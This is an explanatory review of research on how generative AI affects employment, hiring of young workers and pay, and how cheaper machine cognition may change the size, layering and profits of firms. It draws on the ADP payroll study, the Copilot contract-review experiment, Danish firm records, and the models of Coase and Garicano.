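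The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research groups, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The estimate assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. They acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the shortfall. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

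Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that regularly compares AI use with American employment data, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment in its analysis of 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations had not clearly shifted in step with AI's arrival either. In an earlier edition, the lab found that the mix changed somewhat more sharply in the first months of AI than when computers spread in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, but that the three shifts were broadly similar, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

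### The dispute over young workers

The most discussed evidence of harm comes from the monthly records of ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used them to compare workers of the same age in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. By September 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The calculation allows for events at each firm, so a company that cut all its staff equally would not add to the gap. The result also held when the study excluded technology firms, and when it excluded jobs that people can do from home.

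The latest version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), extends the data to June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job losses across the economy, but they estimate the gap for young workers in exposed occupations at 19 per cent. This figure comes from a simpler calculation than the earlier 16 per cent. The same calculation gives a gap of about 15 per cent for July 2025, so the gap grew by about four percentage points in 11 months.

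These percentages do not measure how many young people lost work, as Darling explains of the earlier figure. With a gap of 19 per cent, employment in the exposed occupations would have fallen by 11 per cent if employment in the less exposed ones had grown by 10 per cent, but would hardly have fallen at all if that growth had been 23 per cent.

Other researchers see a similar pattern. An indicator from the ifo Institute in Munich, described in *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), shows employment of people starting their careers falling in occupations highly exposed to AI, while overall employment is stable. Clemens Fuest, the institute's president, said there was "no sign so far of broad job losses". Anthropic has found tentative evidence that hiring of Americans aged 22 to 25 has slowed in exposed occupations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for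 Young Workers* (2026).

Critics offered other explanations as soon as the first version appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. The US Federal Reserve raised rates quickly from March 2022. Higher rates especially hurt technology companies, because many of them spend heavily now in the hope of profits years later. These companies employ many people in exposed occupations such as programming, and they had hired unusually large numbers during the pandemic.

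The timing supports the critics. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that interest rates are a more plausible cause than AI because job postings in exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that they also found postings for junior and senior roles had fallen roughly in parallel since then. If AI were replacing beginners in particular, we would expect junior postings to have fallen faster.

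Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment but poorly explain why hiring of beginners fell so much more than other hiring. Their lab, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), reports that the pattern remains after accounting for interest rate changes and remote work.

In their August revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless concede several points, summarised by 冷眸 (2026) in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*. The gap narrows after accounting for education. Part of it opened before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. With improved data, the estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the exact statistical method. They describe the gap as a correlation and do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

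Unemployment has not visibly risen among recent graduates as a group. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. The graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

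Fairlie and Wu's result is consistent with the payroll data. Many graduates never enter highly exposed occupations, and one who can't find a programming job may become a teacher or work in a shop instead. That graduate isn't counted as a young programmer, but isn't unemployed either. They may still be worse off in the second job, but the unemployment rate doesn't measure that.

### A natural experiment with a coding assistant

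To separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, economists need firms that face the same economy in the same month but start using AI at different times, for reasons unrelated to their hiring. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used the way large companies buy software to find such firms. They studied 5,414 companies that stored their code on GitHub before January 2023, when Microsoft launched the business version of GitHub Copilot. These companies employed 38 per cent of American programmers.

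At a large company, lawyers, security staff and buyers have to approve a new tool before programmers can install it, and bringing them together takes time. Each company in the study had a date for reviewing its GitHub contract, when these people would meet anyway. Companies had set those dates before Copilot existed, so a company with a review in February 2023 could buy Copilot more easily than a similar company with a review in October.

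Raymond and Dillon compared companies that had reached their review with companies still waiting for theirs. A year after the review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot and were hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month. Because the review changed the decision of only about one company in five, the effect on those companies must have been several times larger than the average. The researchers estimated that those companies made 29 per cent fewer technical hires per quarter, or about 39 instead of 55.

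Hiring fell most for junior software engineers, by roughly 40 per cent. Firms hired as many experienced software engineers as before, but those they hired had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to have an advanced degree. Hiring for junior technical jobs that involved less coding did not clearly fall. Copilot reduced the share of junior technical recruits in coding-heavy roles from 72 to 52 per cent.

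Companies did not lay off more people. The drop of 16 hires a quarter was too small to change the size of a workforce that averaged about 8,000 people, and technical headcount stayed the same over the year. There were fewer vacancies, but they did not take longer to fill, so hiring fell because companies wanted fewer people, not because they struggled to find them.

A contract review might coincide with a company's annual budget, which could affect hiring with or without AI. Raymond and Dillon checked for this in two ways. They found that reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and that hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals did not fall after the launch. The study is the strongest evidence that AI itself has reduced some hiring.

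It also gives critics of the payroll study considerable support. Companies that never bought Copilot cut their monthly hiring rate from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent of their workforce between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that wider economic conditions explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. Attributing the whole fall to AI would therefore overstate AI's effect by a factor of at least two.

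The results apply to large companies that bought Copilot because of a well-timed review, and companies that were more eager to buy it may have responded differently. The data end in June 2025, before most companies had coding agents. One author works for Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the data on which companies bought Copilot.

### Denmark and 41 other countries

Denmark has unusually good records for following firms after they adopt AI. Statistics Denmark asks firms about their AI use, and a separate register records every wage payment in the country each month. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, combined the two sources for Danmarks Nationalbank, the central bank. They compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

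Bonin and colleagues measured how far each firm's employment later departed from its 2021–22 trend. Comparing headcounts directly would have been misleading because adopters were larger and employed more people in exposed occupations. Relative to trend, employment at adopters was about 6 per cent lower than at non-adopters after two years and about 11 per cent lower by late 2025.

A firm that falls below its previous growth path may still be growing. If a firm with 50 employees had been growing by 5 per cent a year, it would have about 58 after three more years at that rate. If it ended up 11 per cent below that, it would still have grown to about 52.

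The entire gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment ended about 15 per cent below trend. Employment at larger adopters stayed on trend, although they moved some of it out of exposed occupations. Across all adopters, employment fell about 25 per cent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 per cent below in others. The number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell about 24 per cent below trend because adopters hired fewer people, not because they dismissed more. Wages did not change.

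Bonin and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not show that AI caused the gap. A manager who decides to run a firm with fewer workers may both buy AI and stop hiring. The method also assumes that growth in 2021 and 2022, when firms were recovering from the pandemic, was a good guide to the next three years. Raymond and Dillon found that future Copilot users had an unusually strong hiring boom in 2021 and a steep fall in 2022. If small Danish adopters had a similar boom, some of their later shortfall would have happened without AI. But the end of a boom would not easily explain why the losses were so much greater in exposed occupations.

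An earlier Danish study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2025), found that using chatbots had no significant effect on workers' pay or hours. It linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than about 2 per cent. Workers reported saving only about 3 per cent of their time, which gave employers little reason to change pay or staffing.

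Differences in timing and in who was surveyed help reconcile the two studies. Humlum and Vestergaard covered roughly the first two years after ChatGPT, and the central bank's gap nearly doubled in the year after that. The central bank also found that adopters mainly held back on new recruits. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people who already had jobs, so their survey would miss people those firms never hired.

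The broadest study of adopters points to a gentler change. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) analysed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They counted a company as an AI adopter if it advertised jobs that involved using generative AI. They then compared adopters' branches and subsidiaries in other countries with similar ones belonging to other companies. This comparison is fairer than one between the parent companies because a subsidiary's local business conditions are less likely to influence its parent's decision to adopt AI.

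Juniors' share of the workforce at the adopters' subsidiaries fell, mainly because the number of senior employees grew. For example, if an office with 40 junior and 60 senior employees hires 20 more seniors, the junior share falls from 40 to 33 per cent without any junior losing a job.

Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, Chandar and Klein Teeselink separate a productivity effect from changes in the tasks that people do. In their account, the productivity effect applies to the whole firm, while the changes in tasks can differ between junior and senior workers. They find only suggestive evidence of modest growth in productivity and total employment. Senior employment also shifted towards occupations exposed to AI, which is easier to explain if experienced workers direct and check what AI produces than if AI simply replaces people in those occupations.

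### Customer service

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that AI made customer support agents 15 per cent faster. At that rate, an employer could handle the same number of problems with 13 per cent fewer agents.

Employment of the youngest American customer service representatives has fallen since ChatGPT's release, while employment of older ones has remained fairly stable or grown, according to ADP records presented in a policy brief by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Yet novices had gained most from the assistant in the experiment. Raymond and Dillon saw the same contrast among programmers, and conclude that a tool can help beginners most without making firms hire more of them.

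### Pay

Employers who need less labour can also respond by raising pay more slowly, but two recent American pay figures are not good evidence about AI. Wages and salaries fell by 0.4 per cent after inflation in the year to June 2026. Workers' share of what businesses outside farming produced fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese account of a report by the American broadcaster CNBC. Both declines followed unusually fast pay growth during the pandemic, when workers were scarce. Since then, well-paid industries such as technology have been cutting jobs while restaurants, hotels and hospitals have been hiring, which lowers the average wage even if nobody's pay is cut.

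The study behind much of that September report is *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), by two economists at the investment firm Apollo. They used Anthropic's records of what people do with Claude to sort 321 occupations into high and low exposure to AI, and compared how wages and employment in the two groups changed between 2015 and 2025. After 2023, real wages in highly exposed occupations lagged by 6.7 per cent. Edlich and Slok found no effect on employment, and suggest that firms are keeping AI's productivity gains by holding down pay.

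They describe the 6.7 per cent as a decline in wage growth, but they appear to mean that pay ended up 6.7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. They estimate that 5.8 million workers lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7 per cent of a salary of about $72,000. A 6.7 per cent fall in the growth rate itself, say from 3 per cent to 2.8, would mean a much smaller loss.

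The result is fragile because only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed. Edlich and Slok report that service workers' pay lagged by 24.3 per cent and that of the lowest-paid quarter by 10.7 per cent, while top earners saw no significant effect. These estimates are even more fragile because the 11 occupations are divided among the groups, so one or two unusual occupations could produce a very large figure.

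Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute told CNBC that the sample was too small for a convincing conclusion, and that cheaper software might leave companies with more money to spend on other kinds of work. If pay rose there, programmers' pay would look worse by comparison even if it had not fallen. Daron Acemoglu also saw no convincing evidence yet that AI had substantially changed pay in any industry or group, but he thought that in the United States it might eventually lower wages more than employment. American workers change jobs often and have a relatively weak safety net, so they may have to accept lower pay when workers in other countries would stay unemployed.

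The Danish central bank's data and the 2025 version of the ADP study show the reverse of Edlich and Slok's pattern. Firms changed how many people they employed, and pay hardly moved. Slower hiring of beginners would also tend to raise an occupation's average wage, since beginners earn less than their colleagues. Edlich and Slok's result would therefore have to come from lower pay for the workers who remain, or from something other than AI.

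Even reliable data on exposure would not predict wages, because AI may take over either the routine or the expert part of a job. David Autor told CNBC how computers had affected two occupations over 40 years. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32 per cent and their wages rose by 39 per cent, while employment of stock clerks grew by 175 per cent and their wages fell by 13 per cent. An average across the two as "exposed occupations" would hide these opposite changes in employment and wages.

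### Why the results differ

Most of the studies that separate hiring from layoffs agree that employers who cut back did so by hiring less. The reduction fell mainly on people early in their careers in exposed occupations. The studies differ much more on what happened to total employment:

| Study | Comparison | Employment or hiring | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young Americans in more and less exposed occupations | 19% gap | Little change in the 2025 version |
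| Raymond and Dillon | Large firms with earlier and later contract reviews | 29% fewer technical hires, no change in headcount | – |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms that did and did not adopt AI | 11% gap, all from small firms | No change |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Foreign subsidiaries of adopters and other firms | Smaller junior share, more senior staff | – |
| Edlich and Slok | American occupations with high and low AI use | No detectable effect | 6.7% lower |
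| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates and other Americans | No significant rise in unemployment | – |

Studies of exposed occupations and studies of adopting firms tend to err in opposite directions. A slump in technology hiring affects programmers whether or not AI contributes to it, so comparing occupations can make the slump look like an effect of AI. Early adopters are often successful firms that were already growing, so comparing them with other firms may overstate how much AI adds to growth. The heaviest AI spenders in Ramp's data increased employment by about 10 per cent after adopting it, but some of that growth might have happened without AI.

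Raymond and Dillon showed how badly a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead by applying one to their own data. Companies that eventually bought Copilot appeared to cut technical hiring by 10.1 per cent relative to others after ChatGPT came out. By the same method, their technical headcount appeared to rise by 6.7 per cent. Both results came largely from the boom of 2021, which had raised the buyers' hiring to an unsustainable level and left them with a larger workforce.

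Firms may also change their plans before they adopt AI. A manager who expects AI to do much of a junior analyst's work next year may leave a vacancy unfilled now. A record of when firms adopted AI would miss such early decisions, but a measure of exposure to AI can pick them up. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), a monthly report from a workforce data firm, therefore follows both occupations and firms.

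Hiring also responds much sooner than headcount. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, a tenth of whom leave every year, and it normally replaces them all. If it cuts hiring by 30 per cent, it will have 970 employees after one year and about 920 after three, without dismissing anyone. A researcher would see the 30 per cent fall in job advertisements at once, but could easily miss the 3 per cent fall in headcount in the first year among other changes. This helps explain why a large fall in hiring left headcount unchanged in Raymond and Dillon's study, and it is consistent with the Danish study, in which headcount at the larger firms stayed on trend.

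A large effect on a small group barely changes a national total. If young people in exposed occupations made up 2 per cent of all workers, a 19 per cent fall in their employment would reduce the total by less than 0.4 per cent, even if none of them found other work. In Denmark, the firms that adopted AI and shrank employed too few people to affect national employment. Highly exposed industries did lose jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that pattern to firms' adoption of AI. The rest arose because these industries contained more firms that were shrinking anyway.

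Adding up the results for individual firms can overstate or understate job losses across the economy. If a young programmer whom a bank does not hire finds work at a small company, the loss to the economy is smaller than the bank's figures suggest. A firm that uses AI may grow by taking customers from a rival, which then cuts jobs. A study of adopters would include the firm's growth but not the rival's job losses.

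Most of the data also describe older tools or a short period. Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions during Raymond and Dillon's study, and the Danish firms adopted AI in 2023. The longest of these records covers less than four years after ChatGPT's release, whereas newspaper advertising revenue was still rising ten years after the web's commercial start. Employers who have responded only by hiring less will not feel the consequences for some time. If they recruit fewer junior engineers every year, they will later have fewer people to promote to senior posts, unless AI has also reduced the need for senior engineers by then.

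## How cheaper cognition changes the size and structure of firms

A firm that hires fewer beginners ends up with a different mix of staff, even if its headcount stays the same. AI could also change how much work a firm does with its own employees and how many of them each manager supervises. Economists had theories about both long before AI.

### Why firms do some work themselves

In principle, a company could employ nobody and buy everything it needs from outsiders. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, and agree a separate contract for each exchange. An employee signs one contract and agrees to follow the employer's directions within limits. This arrangement is especially useful when the employer can't say in advance exactly what it will need.

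Managing people also costs money, and Coase expected that cost to rise as a firm grows, because its managers organise more varied work in more places and make more mistakes. A firm therefore grows until organising one more piece of work inside costs as much as buying it on the market or leaving it to another firm.

A new technology can lower both the cost of organising work inside a firm and the cost of using the market. Coase wrote that the telephone would tend to make firms larger because it made distant work cheaper to organise. In a footnote he added that most inventions also change the cost of using the market. If the telephone reduced that cost more than the cost of organising, firms would get smaller.

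AI could lead firms to buy more work from contractors or to do more of it themselves. Suppose a job costs $1,000 whoever does it. Finding, negotiating with and checking a contractor adds $300, while managing an employee adds $250, so the firm does the job itself. If AI cuts the cost of using a contractor by 60 per cent and the cost of managing an employee by 40 per cent, the contractor adds $120 and the employee $150, so the firm hires the contractor. If the percentages are reversed, the contractor adds $180 and the employee $100, and the firm has even more reason to keep the job in-house. We can't use Coase's theory to predict which will happen without evidence on how far each cost falls.

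### Agents that search, bargain and contract

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents may be able to very cheaply learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them. An agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once, and it can bargain for months because its time costs little more than the computing it uses.

Anthropic tried this on a small scale in December 2025. Claude interviewed the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them. The 69 participants each had $100 to spend, according to NDTV. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. The goods included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Hiring a supplier is much harder because the buyer often can't inspect the work beforehand and may have to enforce the contract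 a year later.

Researchers are also studying agents in more demanding settings. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which agents for customers and businesses find each other, negotiate and pay. Its purpose is partly to measure how easily the agents can be manipulated. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) sets out an experiment on bargaining between firms in a supply chain. The experiment varies the model's strength, developer and instructions to find out which affect the deal.

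Cheap AI agents can also make markets more expensive to use. If job applicants can send hundreds of tailored letters at almost no cost, employers have more to read and may find it harder to pick the right person. Shahidi and colleagues also expect some sellers to make their prices harder to compare so that agents can't easily find the best offer.

Two recent papers nevertheless predict that AI will break up work that firms now do together. *Going Headless?* (2026) looks at companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as law and accounting. Customers have bought these bundles because connecting separate components and fixing the resulting errors used to cost more. If an agent can connect the components, customers will pay extra only for the parts that remain hard to assemble. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds that knowledge is going out of date faster, which makes it more expensive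 for firms to maintain a wide range of skills in-house.

*The Headless Firm* also explains why some work will probably stay within a single firm. A hospital that keeps years of patient records in one company's software can't easily switch, so the supplier could raise its price. Owning the system avoids this risk. Responsibility is another reason to keep work in-house. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that a firm may have to defend an AI-supported decision as its own, even if outsiders did most of the work. For example, a bank that refuses someone a loan can't satisfy a regulator by saying that an agent bought the credit assessment from the cheapest supplier.

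*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes the opposite prediction, that AI will make firms larger. A firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all its others, whereas it has to train employees one at a time. Agents may also keep improving as they receive more data, which would give large firms lower costs than small ones. And if agents make it cheaper to coordinate different activities, a firm can expand into more industries. This argument is strongest for firms with valuable data of their own, because improvements that come from a new model anyone can rent are available to small rivals at the same time.

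Some firms have brought work inside. Hasan and colleagues report that the payments company Klarna used generative AI to cut what it paid marketing agencies by 37 per cent, while the time needed for a campaign fell from six weeks to seven days. Many firms in Ramp's payment records stopped using freelance platforms while their spending on AI rose. A firm that replaces a freelancer with a chatbot still buys something from outside, but one of its own employees now directs the work. By Coase's definition, this makes the firm larger even if its headcount does not change.

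### Why firms have layers

The cost of knowledge helps determine who makes which decisions in a firm. The economist Luis Garicano explained this in 2000 with a model in which employees must solve problems to produce anything. Front-line workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to experts, who know more but have limited time. A law firm works this way when junior lawyers prepare documents and partners handle the difficult points.

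The firm has to decide how much its front-line workers should learn. Suppose each worker meets 100 problems a week: 70 routine, 15 uncommon, 10 rare and 5 very rare. The firm pays $120 a week for each of these groups that a worker knows how to handle. An expert costs $1 a minute and needs ten minutes to answer a question. Asking about the uncommon problems would cost $150 a week, so it's cheaper for workers to learn them. Asking about the rare ones costs only $100, so workers pass those on, along with the very rare ones. Each worker then asks 15 questions a week, which take 150 minutes to answer. An expert with a 40-hour week can therefore support 16 workers, a number economists call the span of control.

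The table shows what happens when questions become quicker to answer or knowledge becomes cheaper:

| | Minutes per question | Weekly cost of learning each group | Problems workers solve themselves | Workers per expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10 | $120 | 85 | 16 |
| Cheaper communication | 6 | $120 | 70 | 13 |
| Much cheaper communication | 4 | $120 | 70 | 20 |
| Cheaper knowledge | 10 | $80 | 95 | 48 |

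When questions become quicker to answer, it is no longer worth teaching workers to handle uncommon problems, so they send more questions to experts. The number of workers each expert supports can rise or fall, because experts receive more questions but spend less time on each. When knowledge becomes easier to acquire, workers learn to handle rare problems too. They ask fewer questions, so each expert can support more workers.

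Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, tested these predictions on about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and Europe. They illustrate the difference with ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, an ambassador could decide on war and peace because asking the government at home took too long. Faster communication took that power away. But nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because they have better access to medical information.

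The researchers asked plant managers which decisions they could make without approval from headquarters, such as hiring a permanent worker or introducing a product. They combined the answers with records of each firm's technology. They treated enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which brings a company's data on orders, stocks, staff and finances into one system, as a sign that managers could get information more easily. They treated computer-aided design and manufacturing software as the same sign for production workers, and intranets, the private networks that link a company's sites, as a sign of easier communication.

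Plant managers had more freedom in firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP) software and less in firms with intranets. In firms with design and manufacturing software, workers had more control over their tasks and managers supervised more people. Intranets had no clear effect on workers' control over their tasks or on how many people managers supervised.

The effects on plant managers were modest. In the 2013 version of the paper, ERP was associated with about 0.19 standard deviations more freedom for them, enough to lift an average manager above about 58 per cent of the others. Intranets were associated with a decrease of about the same size. Firms choose their own technology, so other differences between them might explain part of this. But well-run or modern firms would tend to have both technologies, and it's hard to see why being well run or modern would push managers' freedom in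 opposite directions. As a further check, the researchers used distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP company, is based. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, and their plant managers had more freedom. This estimate of ERP's effect was many times larger but very imprecise.

These results give a reason why AI might affect firms differently from the web. Email and intranets made it easier to ask an expert, which moved decisions up the hierarchy. A language model can answer a worker's question directly, which should move decisions down. The contrast isn't complete, since the web also made information easier to find, and AI can help an expert answer more questions. AI can also do front-line work, which Garicano's original model did not include.

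### What changes when AI joins the hierarchy

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to this model. Each agent knows as much as a person at some level of the hierarchy, and firms can rent as many copies as they can pay for. The effects depend on how much the AI knows and whether it can work alone or only give advice.

If AI can work alone but knows only about as much as a front-line worker, it takes over routine work, and the more knowledgeable front-line workers become problem solvers. The best experts switch to helping AI agents, so people who stay in front-line jobs get help from less knowledgeable colleagues and produce less. An expert's span, the number of people or agents they can support, depends on how often those people or agents need help. If workers solved 60 per cent of problems alone and the AI agents that replace them solve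 80 per cent, half as many questions reach the expert, who can support twice as many agents. Spans therefore widen for experts whose workers knew less than the AI and narrow for those whose workers knew more.

AI that knows as much as an expert has the opposite effect on jobs. The least knowledgeable workers can get help from it cheaply, and some problem solvers move down to front-line work. The remaining human experts each help more workers. In this model, AI can move people either way between problem solving and routine work, whereas easier communication always moves them toward routine work because the best experts can then help larger teams.

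When AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable workers gain most, because it helps them without competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable workers would be better off with AI that can work on its own, since they could direct it, and total output would also be higher. Ide and Talamàs suggest that this difference explains why assistants have helped novices most in experiments, while employers have advertised fewer entry-level office jobs.

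Their main results assume that there is always more work than people and computers can do, so nobody is unemployed. If computing is so plentiful that there is no longer enough work, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. The same AI could also affect countries differently. Where the population is highly educated, it may only match front-line workers, but elsewhere it may match the experts.

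In this model, an AI agent that can't solve a problem passes it on, as a person would. But real language models often give a wrong answer that looks right. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds the cost of checking answers. People can check answers only in areas they know, so a firm that uses AI still needs employees with much of the knowledge that AI was supposed to replace.

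In Xu and colleagues' model, a firm that gives front-line tasks to AI hires fewer juniors but expects them to know more, because they now check and correct the AI's work. A firm can hire juniors who know less if it uses AI to help them do those tasks, to answer their questions, or to help experts answer them. A single product can be used in more than one of these ways. GitHub Copilot does a junior's work when it writes a whole block of code, but helps the junior do it when it suggests the next line.

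In all these cases, spans of control first narrow and then widen. Suppose a firm has 100 front-line workers and 10 experts, and AI starts doing 40 per cent of the front-line work. The firm now needs only 60 workers, but the hard problems still reach the experts, so the span falls from 10 workers per expert to 6. If better AI and more knowledgeable workers later halve the number of problems that reach the experts, five experts are enough and the span rises to 12. A firm that cuts its experts as soon as it adopts AI could therefore have too few to handle the hard problems.

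| Change | Spans of control | Front-line and entry-level jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper communication (Garicano) | Wider or narrower | Workers solve fewer problems themselves |
| Cheaper knowledge (Garicano) | Wider | Workers solve more problems themselves |
| AI works alone at a worker's level (Ide and Talamàs) | Wider for some experts, narrower for others | Fewer people do front-line work |
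| AI works alone at an expert's level (Ide and Talamàs) | Wider | More people do front-line work |
| AI does front-line tasks (Xu and colleagues) | Narrower, then wider | Fewer jobs, with higher requirements |
| AI assists front-line workers (Xu and colleagues) | Narrower, then wider | Lower requirements |
| AI replaces or assists experts (Xu and colleagues) | Narrower, then wider | Lower requirements |

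### One engineer in place of four

A project at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco suggests how far a team can shrink. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how one engineer built a digital signature service with four AI agents in August and September 2025. The bank had planned 18 weeks for a team of four, but the engineer finished in nine weeks. The engineer accepted 90 per cent of the AI's code without major changes, and final testing found one fault. Staff cost 60,000 reais instead of the planned 492,000, and AI cost another 5,000 to 7,000.

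Some of these comparisons are generous. The bank's teams of four had previously delivered four or five features in 12 weeks, so such a team might have finished this project's five in 12 to 15 weeks. At that pace, the time saved is 25 to 40 per cent, although the saving in labour is still very large. The study also reports the fall in hours per unit of work, from 8.93 to 2.2, as 51 per cent, but it is about 75 per cent. Several of the researchers work for the bank, and nobody outside it audited the figures.

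Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute much of the time saved to easier coordination. Questions that once required a meeting between specialists took minutes instead of days. A team of four has six pairs of people who may need to talk, and a team of nine has 36, so removing people also removes a lot of communication. In Coase's terms, the cost of organising work inside the firm fell.

The engineer relied on other employees to test the service and check that people with disabilities could use it. Each piece of work still took 15 to 20 days, even as coding became faster, because it had to wait for these checks. With eight years of experience, four of them with the bank's systems, the engineer also had unusually broad knowledge and could recognise when the AI had misunderstood how an old program worked.

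If that person had left, the project would have lost the only person who understood it. Vilas Boas and colleagues therefore think that two engineers, with part-time help from a product specialist, would work better, though they have not tested this. Even if such small teams become common, the bank need not shrink, because it could use the other engineers to start more projects.

### What larger data sets show about firms

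The evidence from studies of many firms is mixed so far on whether AI makes firms larger or smaller. Small Danish firms that adopted AI fell behind their earlier trend, while the American firms in Ramp's data that spent the most on AI added staff. Neither result is clearly due to AI.

The evidence is better on the balance between junior and senior employees. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 to 10 per cent within six quarters, mainly by hiring less, while senior employment hardly changed. A firm that began with two juniors for every senior would then have about 1.8. Chandar and Klein Teeselink found the same shift toward senior staff at foreign subsidiaries, mostly because senior employment grew.

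Both findings match the early stage that Xu and colleagues predict, in which each manager supervises fewer people. They don't fit the idea that AI is already making firms flatter, since flatter firms would normally have fewer senior people for each junior one. But job titles are an imperfect guide, because many senior employees don't manage anyone. A company can also remove a layer of managers while hiring more senior specialists. A company that announces such a cut may be responding to AI, but it may also be reversing earlier over-hiring or trying to make decisions faster.

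AI could help people start businesses without first hiring a programmer or a designer. The number of new businesses is weak evidence for this, because many never employ anyone and some people start one after losing a job. Start-ups known for high sales and tiny staffs are also a poor sample, because similar start-ups that failed get much less attention. A fair test would compare all start-ups of the same age and industry before and after AI, and would count contractors and payments to AI companies. A start-up with ten employees that rents its models and computing may depend on thousands of people at other firms. Coase would recognise this as a decision to buy work from other firms instead of hiring people to do it.

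## Who profits when output becomes cheap to produce

A start-up that rents its models and computing has to pay the firms that own them, and it may also have to pay to advertise its product. How much of its revenue it keeps depends on what is scarce, because when one input becomes cheap, profit tends to move to whatever is still scarce and needed alongside it.

Suppose a loaf sells for $4. Flour costs $2, wages and fuel cost $1.50, and the owner of the oven keeps 50 cents. Then the cost of flour falls to 20 cents. If every oven in town is already full and nobody can build another, the town gets no more bread, so a loaf still sells for $4 and the oven's owner keeps $2.30. If anyone can buy an oven, new bakers will undercut one another until a loaf sells for about $2.20, and customers will keep the whole saving. In either case, the miller gains nothing if other millers can make flour just as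 cheaply.

In AI, machine cognition is the flour, and several things could be the oven:

| What may stay scarce | Why it could matter more | What would support the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention and customer relationships | More products compete for the same people | Sellers spend a rising share of revenue on advertising and platform commissions |
| Private data | Rivals can rent the same model but not the same records | Firms with such data keep their prices after rivals adopt the same model |
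| Trust and legal responsibility | Somebody has to answer for mistakes | Customers pay more for the same document when a licensed or insured firm signs it |
| Physical assets | Somebody still has to test a drug or put up a building | Laboratories and builders earn more in fields where AI produces more designs |
| Computing capacity | Every answer uses chip time | Chip prices and rents hold up even as supply grows |

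Each test needs a comparison over time, because trusted names and private records were valuable long before AI. Attention and computing are the easiest to study, because marketplaces record sales and chip makers publish accounts.

### Three times as many books

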